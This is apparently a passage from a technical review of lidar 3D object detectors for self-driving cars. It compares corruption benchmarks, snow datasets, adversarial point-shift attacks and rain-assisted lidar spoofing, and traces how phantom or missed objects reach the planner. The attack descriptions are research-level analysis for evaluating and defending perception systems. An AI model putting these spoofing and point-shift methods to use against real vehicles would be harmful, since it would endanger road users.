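$A_l$ is the detector's accuracy at severity $l$, and $B_l$ is the baseline's. With the two nuScenes-C averages, the formula gives PointPillars a score of (1 − 0.234) / (1 − 0.498), or 1.53, so its error is about 1.5 times CenterPoint's. This comparison is more useful for safety than the drop from clear-weather accuracy, because safety in snow depends on how many cars the detector still finds.

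### Which faults cost most

The next table shows how much each of four detectors' scores drops, as a percentage of its score on undamaged data, calculated from the results of Dong and colleagues. Focals Conv and BEVFusion combine lidar with cameras, and the other two use lidar alone.

| Fault | PV-RCNN, KITTI-C | Focals Conv, KITTI-C | CenterPoint, nuScenes-C | BEVFusion, nuScenes-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
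| Snow | 38 | 60 | 6 | 8 |
| Rain | 39 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Fog | 6 | 48 | 26 | 21 |
| Fewer points | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random noise on all points | 23 | 4 | 23 | 11 |
| Narrower field of view | – | – | 65 | 60 |
| Moving objects smeared | 35 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| Error in correcting for the car's own motion | – | – | 81 | 60 |
| Lidar and camera misaligned in space | – | 50 | – | 0 |
| Lidar and camera out of step in time | – | – | – | 28 |

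Dong and colleagues conclude that motion-related faults do the most damage. The most damaging is an error in correcting for the car's own movement. Because the car moves while its lidar completes a scan, software shifts the points as if the lidar had measured them all at one instant. To simulate mistakes in this step, the researchers added random errors to the car's estimated position and heading. A typical error moves a point 50 metres away by about one metre at the mildest level and about five metres at the harshest.

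Errors that large would ruin almost any detector's boxes, while even the most severe thinning leaves 70% of the points. Nobody has calibrated the five levels of one fault against those of another, so the ranking partly reflects how severe the researchers made each test. The ranking is good evidence that detectors depend on accurate motion correction, but it only weakly supports the claim that motion correction errors are the fault most likely to cause trouble on the road.

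PointPillars loses 54% of its AP in simulated rain on KITTI-C but none on nuScenes-C, although the team used the same rain simulator at the same rates for both. Dong and colleagues think the detectors trained on nuScenes cope better because that dataset includes real rain. The scoring rules may matter as much, because a box that rain has shifted slightly can fail KITTI's overlap test and still pass nuScenes' looser test of the box's centre.

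Rain and snow also affect every lidar-only detector in KITTI-C almost equally, differing by about one percentage point at most. This similarity is probably weak evidence about real precipitation, because KITTI-C simulates both with the same program and the same rates.

### How the detectors compare

Detectors that are more accurate on undamaged data generally remain more accurate on damaged data, but the benchmarks disagree about which designs are otherwise more robust. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied 25 faults at six severities to 7,481 KITTI scenes, producing more than 1.1 million damaged scans. Among the eight lidar detectors they tested, those using voxels resisted most faults better than purely point-based ones. Detectors that output boxes in one step did better than those that refine them in a second.

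Dong and colleagues found no clear difference in robustness between voxel-based and point-based detectors, or between one-step and two-step detectors. SECOND, which uses voxels and one step, has an RCE of 13.7%, and PointRCNN, which uses points and two steps, has 13.6%. The two worst of their six lidar detectors were 3DSSD at 24.3% and PointPillars at 16.5%. The designers of both aimed for speed, so the team suggests a trade-off between speed and robustness. SECOND is a strong counterexample, because it is about as robust as PointRCNN but took about 13 milliseconds per KITTI scan against PointRCNN's 48 in 2026 measurements on a desktop graphics card.

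Kong and colleagues tested fewer faults, eight at three severities, but on 34 programs, including some that label every point instead of drawing boxes. Dong's team did not simulate several of these faults separately, such as wet roads that absorb the laser light and dark cars that return incomplete echoes. Kong's team found that newer, more accurate programs did not keep a larger share of their accuracy on corrupted data. Both teams use the names KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for datasets, so scores under those names are comparable only if they come from the same benchmark.

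A camera helps when only the lidar data is corrupted. With random noise on the points, Focals Conv, which uses both sensors, loses 4% of its AP, while the lidar-only PV-RCNN loses 23%. In snow, which degrades both sensors' data, Focals Conv loses more than PV-RCNN. Detectors that combine sensors also differ in which one they rely on. Noisy images barely affect TransFusion, but its mAP falls to 9% when the correction for the car's motion is wrong. Noisy images affect FUTR3D more, but its mAP falls only to 32% with the same motion error.

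The results for cameras in bad weather need more caution than those for lidar. Simulated rain lowers the mAP of BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, from 41.7% to 25.0%, but in the real rainy scenes of nuScenes it scores 44.0%, slightly higher than in the sunny ones. The simulated images must be harder for the detector than the real rainy images in nuScenes, and they also affect the weather scores of detectors that combine cameras and lidar.

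### Weather scores in 2026

By 2026, simulated weather barely affected scores on these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboDistill, which combines lidar with an image network trained on millions of general photographs. The table gives AP for cars on KITTI-C, in per cent. The middle column is for a version whose image network was not trained further on driving images.

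| Weather | Focals Conv, the starting point | RoboDistill without the extra training | RoboDistill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 87.0 | 88.1 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 58.0 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 41.3 | 56.8 | 86.8 |
| Fog | 44.6 | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| Strong sunlight | 81.0 | 83.2 | 85.9 |

The extra training accounts for just over half of RoboDistill's improvement on Focals Conv in snow and about two thirds of it in rain. In that training, the team corrupted driving images in the same ways the benchmark does and trained the network to reconstruct the clean versions. This breaks a convention from earlier work on images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) specifies that developers should not train on any of the corruptions in its test, because the test is meant to measure how a model performs on corruptions it wasn't trained on.

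The 2026 scores therefore show that a network can learn to handle snow generated by a known simulator. They are weak evidence about real snow, because Song and colleagues did not test on it. Some of the improvement may also come from training on more driving scenes of any kind.

Even with this preparation, RoboDistill still loses much of its accuracy to motion-related corruptions. Smeared moving objects lower its AP on KITTI-C from 88.1% to 53.2%, and errors in motion correction lower its mAP on nuScenes-C from 70.5% to 48.3%. The paper also lists KITTI-C figures for motion-correction errors, a corruption that Dong's team had left out of that benchmark. These figures match the nuScenes-C ones to the second decimal, so they are probably a copying error.

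The most accurate version of RoboDistill processes three scans a second on a data-centre graphics card, and the fastest version processes about six. Both would be too slow to keep up with a lidar that scans ten times a second.

### Robust training under time and memory limits

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tried to make lidar detectors more robust, smaller and faster. They paired every clean training scan with a corrupted copy, using rain, snow, two kinds of noise, and added or deleted points. To reduce computation, they narrowed the networks' layers and processed fewer points or voxels.

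They also changed the order of training, so that the detector begins with scans that damage affects little. Seven existing detectors examine both versions of each scan, and the program gives the pair a sensitivity score:

$$u = \Delta_{\text{score}} + \Delta_{\text{box}} + 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{miss}}$$

The three terms are the average change in confidence, the average loss of overlap between matching boxes, and the share of boxes without a match. Suppose the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three of those cars in the damaged one. If confidence changes by 0.1 on average and the matching boxes have an average IoU of 0.8, $u$ is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.425.

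These are the team's results for cars on KITTI. "Retrained" means the full-size detector trained on the same mixture of clean and damaged scans.

| Detector | Clean AP | AP with damage | Time per clean scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, original | 80.7% | 61.0% | 48.0 ms |
| PointRCNN, retrained | 80.0% | 64.7% | 46.9 ms |
| PointRCNN, smaller and reordered | 80.0% | 64.4% | 38.5 ms |
| SECOND, original | 81.6% | 62.2% | 12.7 ms |
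| SECOND, retrained | 78.0% | 67.8% | 12.7 ms |
| SECOND, smaller and reordered | 79.1% | 67.1% | 11.8 ms |

Just retraining on damaged scans gives slightly more robustness than the full method. The full method's main advantage is that it keeps nearly all of that gain in a smaller network, and it cuts PointRCNN's peak memory use by more than half. Reordering seems to help by itself. In a separate test with the full-size PointRCNN, it raised AP on damaged scans to 67.1%, from 64.9% with a random order.

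AP on damaged scans rose by an average of 4 percentage points across two datasets, two detectors and three object classes. But pedestrian detection on clean scans can get much worse. On KITTI, SECOND's AP for pedestrians rose from 36.9% to 37.7% on damaged scans but fell from 51.2% to 45.0% on clean ones. Since most driving happens in reasonable weather, that loss would outweigh the gain.

Training cannot restore points that the lidar never recorded. On ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, PointRCNN's AP on damaged scans improved by 15 percentage points for cars within 30 metres, but by only 0.02 points for those beyond 50 metres. Even after the reductions, PointRCNN took half a second per scan on ONCE, far too long for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

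The damaged test scans had the same six faults, at the same severity, as the training scans, so the objection to RoboDistill's scores applies here too. Dong and colleagues found hardly any benefit from general-purpose ways of varying the training data, which did not copy the benchmark's faults. Detectors evidently learn to handle the particular damage in their training scans. Finding out whether simulated damage also prepares them for real weather requires a test on real weather, which Han and colleagues acknowledge they have not done.

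### Better detection in heavier snow

Real scenes recorded in different weather or lighting often differ in other ways too, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the conditions. The benchmarks were designed to avoid this problem. On real nuScenes scenes, for example, CenterPoint's mAP is 57% by day and 31% at night. Darkness is unlikely to be the cause, because a lidar supplies its own light. The night scenes probably contain different traffic, or too few examples of some classes.

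In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) labelled 30,104 cars in lidar scans from snowy roads in Michigan's Upper Peninsula to create a dataset called WADS-3D. They also used CADC, a Canadian winter dataset recorded with a different lidar. They used two filters to count the snowflakes in each scan, and in the worst WADS-3D scans, snowflakes made up 28% of all points. They then grouped the scans from light to heavy snowfall, with about the same number of cars in each group.

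All five detectors tested became more accurate as the snow grew heavier, almost entirely because they missed fewer cars. This happened on WADS-3D, where the detectors had been trained only on clear KITTI scans, and on CADC, where they had been retrained on half the data with the snow filtered out.

When Yang and Bos deleted the snowflakes from the WADS-3D scans, AP rose by an average of 6.7%, so the flakes had been harming detection. But even without the flakes, AP still rose from the light-snow groups to the heavy-snow groups. On CADC, deleting the flakes barely changed the scores or the trend.

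Accuracy rose with snowfall because the average car had more points in heavier snow, and detectors find cars with many points more easily. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82 in WADS-3D and 0.73 in CADC. In CADC, echoes from cars were also stronger in heavier snow. Once the researchers accounted for each car's properties, snowfall barely helped predict whether a detector would find the car.

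### Why cars might return more points

Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on cars causes the increase. Clean car paint acts partly like a mirror, so a beam that strikes it at a shallow angle bounces away from the lidar. Snow scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor, and a thick layer also makes the car bigger. In a companion study, they compared clean and snow-covered vehicles under controlled conditions and found both effects. Two other explanations they consider are that snow smooths the background, which makes cars stand out, and that flakes close to a car blend into its shape.

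The companion study makes the idea plausible, but it has not yet been tested as an explanation for the trend in WADS-3D and CADC. Testing it would require records of how much snow lay on each car. That amount may not match the snowfall, since a car may have just left a garage during heavy snow or still be covered in old snow on a dry day.

Other explanations are at least as simple. People who label point clouds may overlook distant or sparse cars in heavy snow. The remaining labelled cars would then have more points on average, so the detector would appear to miss fewer of them. The researchers also grouped the scans by the number of snow points rather than by their share of the cloud. If the lidar recorded more densely on some drives than on others, those scans would contain more snow points and more points per car, whatever the weather.

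Distance could also contribute. Yang and Bos found no significant correlation between snowfall and distance in WADS-3D, and conclude that nearer cars do not explain the result. But the reported significance levels imply only ten groups of scans, too few to rule out a modest correlation. The measured correlation was −0.28, meaning that cars tended to be nearer in heavier snow, and a car 10% nearer returns about 23% more points.

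Yang and Bos compared lighter snow with heavier snow, so their results don't show that detectors work better in snow than in clear weather. Deleting real falling flakes improved detection on WADS-3D, as the simulations would predict. But simulators such as the one in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* leave out snow that has already landed. If Yang and Bos are right about its effect, these simulators exaggerate how much snow harms the detection of parked cars overall. Yang and Bos did not test pedestrians, who are smaller and less likely to stand still under a layer of snow.

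The study also ranks the detectors, placing SECOND at the top, and concludes that voxel-based detectors resist snow better than point-based ones. The only detector it counts as point-based is Part-A², which Dong's team classifies as voxel-based, so the ranking is weak evidence for this conclusion.

### Training with simulated and real snow

Even an incomplete simulation can be useful for training. In *ReaLiTy and LADS*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) trained PV-RCNN on different sets of 4,000 scans and tested each version on real snow from CADC. Their simulated snow combines a physical model of snowflakes with a neural network that adjusts echo strength to resemble real scans. The table gives AP in per cent.

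| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Clear KITTI | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| KITTI with simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 |
| Half clear KITTI, half real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 |
| Half simulated snow, half real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 |
| Real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 |

For cars, training on simulated snow closes about half the gap between training on clear data and training on real snow. Replacing the clear half of a mixed training set with simulated snow adds about 7 percentage points. Starting from nuScenes instead of KITTI gives similar results. These results are better evidence for simulated snow than any KITTI-C score, because the test scans are real.

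Snow accounts for only part of the gap. CADC used a lidar with 32 beams, compared with KITTI's 64, and according to Yang and Bos its cars are longer and wider than KITTI's. In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that differences in car size alone sharply lowered the scores of detectors trained on one clear-weather dataset and tested on another. A detector trained on real CADC scans learns the sensor's characteristics and the sizes of local cars along with the effects of snow. A detector trained on the simulated snow may also have learned some of the sensor's characteristics, if the network that adjusts the echoes was trained on CADC.

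Separating these effects would require clear-weather scans from the same lidar in the same city. Without them, the 6.8% figure combines the effects of a new place, a new sensor and a new season. Anand and colleagues still found that a developer with only a few thousand real snow scans does better to fill out the training set with simulated snow than with clear-weather scans. Real snow scans are more useful than simulated ones, since replacing half of them with simulated scans lowered AP for cars by 8 percentage points.

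### Spoofing in the rain

Research on spoofing has mostly assumed dry weather. In *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026) studied spoofing and bad weather together, through a review and a simulation covering light, medium and heavy rain. They conclude that rain makes object injection and removal easier to carry out and harder to notice, and makes existing defences less reliable.

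The direction of this result is plausible because rain weakens some real echoes and adds stray points, leaving the detector with poorer data before any attack begins. Several defences also look for irregularities in the point cloud. Shadow-Catcher checks for an empty area behind a solid object, and ADoPT checks whether an object appeared in earlier scans. Raindrops that add points to a real car's shadow, or make the car vanish for a few scans, would cause false alarms. An operator who relaxed the settings to avoid those alarms would let more attacks through.

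The size of the effect on a road is unknown because the benchmark is a simulation under one controlled set-up. It probably also depends on the detector, since simulated rain halved PointPillars' score on KITTI-C but left it unchanged on nuScenes-C. The false-alarm rates for CARLO, Shadow-Catcher and ADoPT come from KITTI or nuScenes scans, mostly in good weather, so they need measuring again in rain before a manufacturer can rely on them.

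## Recent and older detectors under small point shifts, 2026

Snow and sensor noise damage a point cloud in ways that don't depend on the detector. Researchers can also calculate small point shifts that harm a particular detector as much as possible, and use them to test whether more accurate detectors are harder to mislead.

Suppose a car has 400 points, and moving any one of them by a centimetre raises or lowers the detector's confidence by 0.001, depending on the direction. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the total change is typically about √400 × 0.001 = 0.02. If every point moves in the direction that lowers confidence, confidence falls by 400 × 0.001 = 0.4. A real network does not simply add up the effects of individual points, but the example shows why chosen shifts can do far more harm than random ones of the same size.

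The most accurate detector in one comparison was also the least affected by random point shifts. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, moved points in KITTI scans by less than 2 centimetres. The number of objects detected changed by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN, but by at most 3.1% for TED, a more accurate detector from 2023. However, TED detects only cars, which return more points than pedestrians and so are easier to find in a noisy scan.

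*Hi-ALPS* (Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari, 2025) compared random and directed point shifts on six detectors. Random shifts had no significant effect, whereas moving points towards the centre of each object cut mAP to about 75% of its original value. But the directed shifts could also be much larger, so direction explains only part of the difference.

### Detectors with and without anchors

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) tested two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, and two newer ones, FocalFormer3D (2023) and PillarNeSt (2025). The four differ in how they group points and produce boxes.

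PointPillars starts from anchors, which are preset boxes of typical sizes at regular positions over the ground. For each anchor, the network predicts whether it matches an object and how to correct its position, size and heading. The corrected length, for example, is

$$l = l_a\,e^{t}$$

where $l_a$ is the anchor's length and $t$ the network's correction. If the anchor is 4 metres long and $t$ is 0.1, the box is 4.42 metres long.

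The other three detectors don't use anchors. CenterPoint produces a top-down map of the scene whose peaks mark the centres of objects, and predicts each box's size and heading at its peak. PillarNeSt groups points into columns, as PointPillars does, but finds boxes the way CenterPoint does. FocalFormer3D uses voxels and searches the scene in several rounds for objects it missed at first.

The team applied five published attacks to recorded nuScenes and Waymo scans. Four use full knowledge of the detector: one adds points, one removes them, one shifts them, and one disturbs the features the network computes from them. The fifth uses only the detector's output. The table gives each detector's mAP on undamaged nuScenes scans, then the percentage of AP it lost on nuScenes and, in the last column, on Waymo.

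| Detector | Grid | Clean mAP | Cars, points added | Cars, points removed | Cars, points shifted | Pedestrians and cyclists, points shifted | Cars on Waymo, points shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillar | 35.9 | 85.4 | 25.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 9.4 |
| PillarNeSt | pillar | 66.9 | 32.2 | 24.6 | 20.2 | 38.9 | 18.6 |
| CenterPoint | voxel | 58.0 | 3.9 | 15.1 | 65.5 | 85.8 | 91.0 |
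| FocalFormer3D | voxel | 70.5 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 38.9 | 81.5 | 88.5 |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that recent detectors are as vulnerable as older ones, which is a fair rough summary, though the results vary by object class. Averaged over the four attacks that use full knowledge of the detector, the newer PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D each lost about 21% of their AP for cars, while CenterPoint lost 25% and PointPillars 32%. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, PointPillars lost the least (26%) and CenterPoint the most (45%).

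Like RCE, these percentages don't show how high a detector scored to begin with. FocalFormer3D could lose almost half of its mAP on nuScenes and still score as high as PointPillars does on undamaged scans.

The voxel detectors lost far more accuracy than the pillar detectors when points moved, on both datasets. According to the study, this is because voxel detectors depend on fine spatial detail, which pillars average out. But the pillar detectors lost far more accuracy when the attack added points, so neither design is safer in general.

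Chandorkar and colleagues' finding that detectors without anchors resist attacks poorly is weaker. PointPillars is the only detector with anchors, and both voxel detectors lack them, so the study cannot separate the effect of anchors from that of the grid. The finding is plausible, because flattening a single peak in CenterPoint's map can remove an object. But the most useful comparison is PillarNeSt, which finds boxes the same way as CenterPoint. It lost 8.0% of its AP for cars when the attack disturbed the network's features, about as much as PointPillars (8.6%) and half as much as CenterPoint (16.6%). The grid, or the network behind it, therefore seems to matter more than the anchors.

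The attack that used only the detector's output lowered AP by at most 2.6%. The other four attacks need full access to the network, and the team edited stored scans instead of interfering with a lidar. The results therefore measure how sensitive the detectors are, not how often an attack would succeed on a road.

### What mAP leaves out

Chandorkar and colleagues argue that mAP alone is a poor measure of robustness, and score five other factors. For misclassification, they also record changes in confidence and count missed and false objects separately. Confidence matters because AP uses it only to rank boxes. If an attack halved the confidence of every box, AP would stay the same, but some boxes might fall below the driving software's confidence threshold. When points shifted, FocalFormer3D lost less AP for cars than CenterPoint, but its average confidence fell by 59%, compared with 42% for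 CenterPoint.

Most of the errors were missed objects. FocalFormer3D, which was designed to reduce such misses, still missed many when points were shifted. The team attributes this to its attention mechanism, which combines information from the whole scene and could spread the damage from distant points. But CenterPoint has no such mechanism and lost even more AP, so attention can't be the main cause.

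The team's attack success rate excludes objects that the detector already missed in the undamaged scan. An attack succeeds if the detector gets the object wrong or reports it with a confidence below 0.15. Shifting points succeeded 70% of the time on average, while the other three attacks with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 48% to 50% of the time. The stricter definition changed the rates on Waymo by at most two percentage points.

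Localisation error covers the position, size and heading of boxes that still count as correct. Heading accuracy fell most on nuScenes, whose scoring accepts a box if its centre is close enough, even if the box points the wrong way. For a car travelling at 10 metres a second, a 10° heading error puts a forecast based on that heading about 3.5 metres off the true path after two seconds, roughly the width of a lane. CenterPoint and FocalFormer3D still produced relatively precise boxes when the attack disturbed their internal features, but this may only be because they missed the difficult objects and still detected the easy ones.

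To study distance, the team grouped objects into those within 20 metres, at 20 to 35 metres, and at 35 to 50 metres. Attacks usually affected the detection of nearby objects less, as expected, because those objects have more points. But distance made little difference when an attack shifted points or disturbed internal features, a pattern that an average over all distances would hide.

Similarly, objects with more points were usually harder to hide. The exceptions were point shifts against the two voxel detectors and added points against PointPillars. Chandorkar and colleagues note that the voxel detectors lost more on Waymo's dense scans than on nuScenes' sparse ones, and suggest that dense clouds give an attacker more points to manipulate. The comparison is weak evidence for this because Waymo, like KITTI, scores boxes by overlap, which is stricter than nuScenes' rule.

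The last factor is where the damaged points lie within the object. The team drew a second box inside each true box, at 80% of its size, so that about half the points fell inside the smaller box and half outside it. Shifting inner or outer points did about equal harm in most of the cases shown, but removing inner points did more harm than removing outer ones, a difference that a single mAP figure can't show.

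### Why the rankings disagree

In an earlier study, *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022), Zhang, Hou and Yuan reached nearly the opposite conclusion about PointPillars. They applied chosen shifts of up to 10 centimetres to points in KITTI scans. The table gives the percentage of its mAP that each detector kept. The last column averages the results for shifts they had calculated for the other seven detectors.

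| Detector | Family | Clean mAP | Kept, shifts chosen for this detector | Kept, shifts chosen for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | voxel | 74.4 | 80 | 73 |
| Part-A² | voxel | 74.9 | 75 | 66 |
| SECOND | voxel | 69.6 | 71 | 65 |
| PDV | voxel | 75.9 | 62 | 76 |
| PV-RCNN | point-voxel | 71.0 | 50 | 66 |
| 3DSSD | point | 71.5 | 19 | 77 |
| PointRCNN | point | 72.6 | 14 | 65 |
| PointPillars | pillar | 67.2 | 7 | 88 |

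PointPillars was the easiest detector to mislead with shifts chosen for it, but the hardest to mislead with shifts chosen for any other detector. Detector rankings therefore depend heavily on how researchers choose the shifts. This choice probably also explains why PointPillars did so well in 2026. Differences in the data are a less likely explanation, since Zhang and colleagues found similar rankings on Waymo.

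They traced the weakness to PointPillars' use of each point's distances from the centre of its column and from the average position of the column's points. The columns are only 16 centimetres wide, so a shift of 10 centimetres can change these distances completely. Without them, the detector kept 64% of its mAP instead of 7%. Changing the width of the columns did not help.

The voxel detectors' good results are partly an artefact of the test. When a shifted point crosses into another cell, the network groups the points differently, which can make the calculated shifts less effective. Other tests in the same study lowered several voxel detectors' scores further, so Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that voxels are inherently robust.

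Zhang and colleagues also warn that accuracy on undamaged scans does not guarantee robustness. PDV was the most accurate of the eight detectors but kept a smaller share of its mAP than SECOND did. More accurate detectors tended to keep more (the correlation is about 0.57), but with only eight detectors that could easily be chance.

Research on corruption can be reconciled with the 2026 results. Li and colleagues found that voxel detectors withstood most simulated faults better than point-based ones, though Dong and colleagues saw no clear difference. Chandorkar and colleagues compared voxel detectors with pillar detectors and did not test point-based ones. The two lines of research agree on pillars and voxels, because random noise in KITTI-C also harmed PointPillars, which uses pillars, much less than SECOND, which uses voxels.

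Voxels can protect against random noise and still give little protection against shifts chosen by an attacker, because many voxel detectors describe a cell by the average position of its points. If nine points in a cell each move by a typical 3 centimetres in random directions, their average moves by about 1 centimetre, but if all nine move 3 centimetres in the same direction, the average also moves 3 centimetres.

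### Edges and corners

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) studies which parts of an object PointPillars and SECOND depend on. It estimates how much each point contributes to a detection, then combines the results from many KITTI and nuScenes scenes into top-down maps of a typical car or pedestrian.

For cars, the important areas were mostly along the edges and corners. SECOND relied on an L-shaped area along the edges of the box, and PointPillars mainly on the left corner. The L shape makes sense because a lidar usually measures only the two sides of a car that face it. In simulation, disturbing the areas the maps marked as important hid 97% of nearby cars in nuScenes, compared with 73% to 78% for earlier methods that disturbed areas of the same size. Maps made with one detector or dataset also worked on the other, so the dependence is not specific to one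 network.

This result may not contradict Chandorkar and colleagues' finding that removing inner points does more harm, because the two studies divide the car differently. In a box 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the 2026 robustness analysis counts points as outer only if they lie within 45 centimetres of either end or 18 centimetres of either side. Much of the bonnet and windscreen therefore falls inside the inner box, although both are part of the car's visible surface.

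The maps cover only two older detectors, so FocalFormer3D or a detector that also uses cameras might depend on other parts. The car maps use only cars 5 to 8 metres away. You et al. changed stored scans and did not test their results with a real lidar.

### Defences against chosen shifts

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher can't help when the detector outputs no box. An alternative is to look for a shadow without an object, but when You and colleagues rebuilt a program that does this, it raised false alarms in 61% of undamaged KITTI scenes, often because it mistook naturally sparse areas for shadows. The researchers suggest training detectors to rely on more parts of each object, but have not tested this.

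Zhang and colleagues rotated the point cloud before detection, and PointPillars kept 60% of its mAP, up from 7%. When the attacker knew about the rotation, that share fell to 8%.

Training on a mixture of clean and shifted scans worked better. It raised PointPillars' mAP on shifted scans from 4.9% to 44.9%, while its mAP on clean scans fell only from 67.2% to 65.2%. The results for some other detectors look too good. After this training, SECOND scored higher on shifted scans (77.3%) than on clean ones (70.4%), although an attack should not make detection easier. The team had calculated the shifts from the correct boxes, so SECOND may have learned to use the shifts as clues to where the objects were. Such a detector could still fail against shifts calculated in another way.

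## How a detection error reaches the planner

A wrong box affects driving only if it gets through the programs that combine sensor data, track objects from scan to scan and predict where they will go. *SoK*, the survey of attacks on vehicle sensors by Zhang and colleagues, sets out the conditions under which an error passes each of these steps. (Zhang and colleagues here are a different group from the one that tested eight detectors with chosen point shifts in 2022.) The survey's System Error Propagation Graph draws on 121 papers about self-driving cars, ground robots and drones.

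### Nodes, conditions and attributes

The graph has three types of node. An attack node represents someone interfering with a sensor, for example by spoofing a lidar. An error node is a wrong result inside the car's software, such as a false box or a false track. An impact node is an event on the road, such as hard braking or a collision. Arrows lead from attacks through errors to impacts and never form a loop. Several nodes can share one arrow. For instance, a car might disappear from the final list of objects only if both the lidar and the camera miss it.

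Each arrow has conditions, which depend on the attributes of the error. An error passes its attributes on to the next node unless a rule changes them. These three attributes matter most here:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker has no control over the error | The error is roughly as intended, with much uncertainty | The attacker controls the error exactly and reliably |
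| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | The error affects several frames, but not consistently | The error occurs reliably in every frame |
| Distance | Too far away to affect the car directly | Near enough to affect the car soon | Close enough to require an immediate response |

The rules assign these levels, then adjust them for tracking and prediction. If an attack fools the detector in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity is medium at best. Precision is also medium at best if the attacker can't control real-world factors that make the result less accurate. A tracker can raise continuity from medium to high because it keeps an object through frames in which the detector misses it. Prediction can change the distance from medium to close because it extends a position error into the future.

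In the graph, an error caused by lidar spoofing passes through fusion only if the lidar's result prevails when the sensors disagree. It then leads to braking or a collision only if the car is moving and the error is nearby.

One rule requires continuity above medium for a tracking error and above high for a prediction error, but high is the top level, so nothing can meet the second condition. Zhang and colleagues presumably mean "at least" rather than "above", which also fits their examples.

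### Two paths from a phantom car to hard braking

In the paper's worked example, lidar spoofing creates a phantom car in front of a self-driving car with a lidar and a camera. On the direct path, the lidar's detector reports the phantom, fusion accepts it, and the planner brakes because the phantom appears right in front of the car. This path is difficult to exploit because the phantom must appear close to the car, and it is hard to fake a car within about 5 metres of a modern lidar.

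On the longer path, the phantom is farther away and appears to move. The tracker gives it a track, and the prediction program extends the track into the future. If the predicted path conflicts with the car's own, the planner may brake hard. Suppose the false detections start with medium continuity and medium distance:

| Stage | Continuity | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar detection | medium | medium | The detector reports the phantom in some scans |
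| Fusion | medium | medium | The phantom survives if the lidar dominates |
| Tracking | high | medium | The track fills the gaps between detections |
| Prediction | high | close | The predicted path crosses the car's own |
| Planning | high | close | The planner brakes hard |

How hard the planner brakes for a phantom object depends on the object's predicted motion as well as its position. If the self-driving car is travelling at 10 metres a second towards a stationary phantom 40 metres ahead, it can stop in time by braking gently, at 1.25 metres per second squared. If the tracker instead estimates that the phantom is approaching at 10 metres a second, the predicted collision is two seconds away, and the planner may brake hard even though the false points are no closer.

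Zhang and colleagues find this path more plausible than the direct one, but it depends on a false object that keeps appearing and moves believably. They cite earlier work in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. Real driving software also has safeguards that research set-ups often leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's track before predicting its path, and may make no prediction if the object is moving too slowly. A researcher who connects only a detector, a tracker and a prediction network may therefore find a dangerous reaction that would not occur in Apollo.

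The direct path may be easier than the example suggests when the car is moving fast. A phantom is "close" if it requires an immediate response. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car braking hard at 6 metres per second squared needs 23 metres to stop, so a phantom 20 metres ahead would count as close even though it is well beyond 5 metres. In the 2025 road tests, Sato and colleagues produced a false wall at about 20 metres, but only with an older lidar.

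### A missed car on the way to a collision

Now suppose a real car is stopped in the lane and its points disappear, so the lidar's detector reports nothing there. If the lidar dominates fusion, the combined list of objects omits the car too. The tracker eventually drops the car's track, the prediction program has nothing to predict, and the planner treats the lane as free. In the graph, this path ends in a collision only if continuity is high, the obstacle is close and the self-driving car is moving. Medium continuity is enough for unnecessary braking, which fits Sato and colleagues' point that a removal has to last longer than an injection.

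If the camera still detects the car, it can keep the error from reaching the planner, depending on how the software settles disagreements between sensors. Suppose each sensor misses a given car in 10% of scans, independently of the other. If the software keeps every object that either sensor reports, it misses the car in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of scans. If it requires both sensors to agree, it misses the car in 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The effect is reversed for phantoms, as with Apollo's rule for combining lidar and radar. The graph uses the same condition, "lidar dominates", for phantoms and missed cars, so it doesn't show that a system can be well protected against one and poorly against the other.

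In practice, a camera may not help at all, as in the Autoware simulations by Yoshida and colleagues.

### When tracking protects the car and when it prolongs an error

Trackers generally wait before they trust a new object and are slow to give up an established one. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, describe commonly recommended settings for camera trackers. *aUToTrack* (2019) presents a system for a self-driving competition, and *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) a recent tracker for cameras on motorways at night. Their rules differ a good deal:

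| Tracker | New object | Established object |
|---|---|---|
| Settings in Jia and colleagues, at 30 frames a second | Gets a track after 6 frames in a row with a detection (0.2 seconds) | Loses its track after 60 frames without one (2 seconds) |
| *aUToTrack* | Loses its track after one missed frame during a trial period | Loses its track after 5 missed frames in a row |
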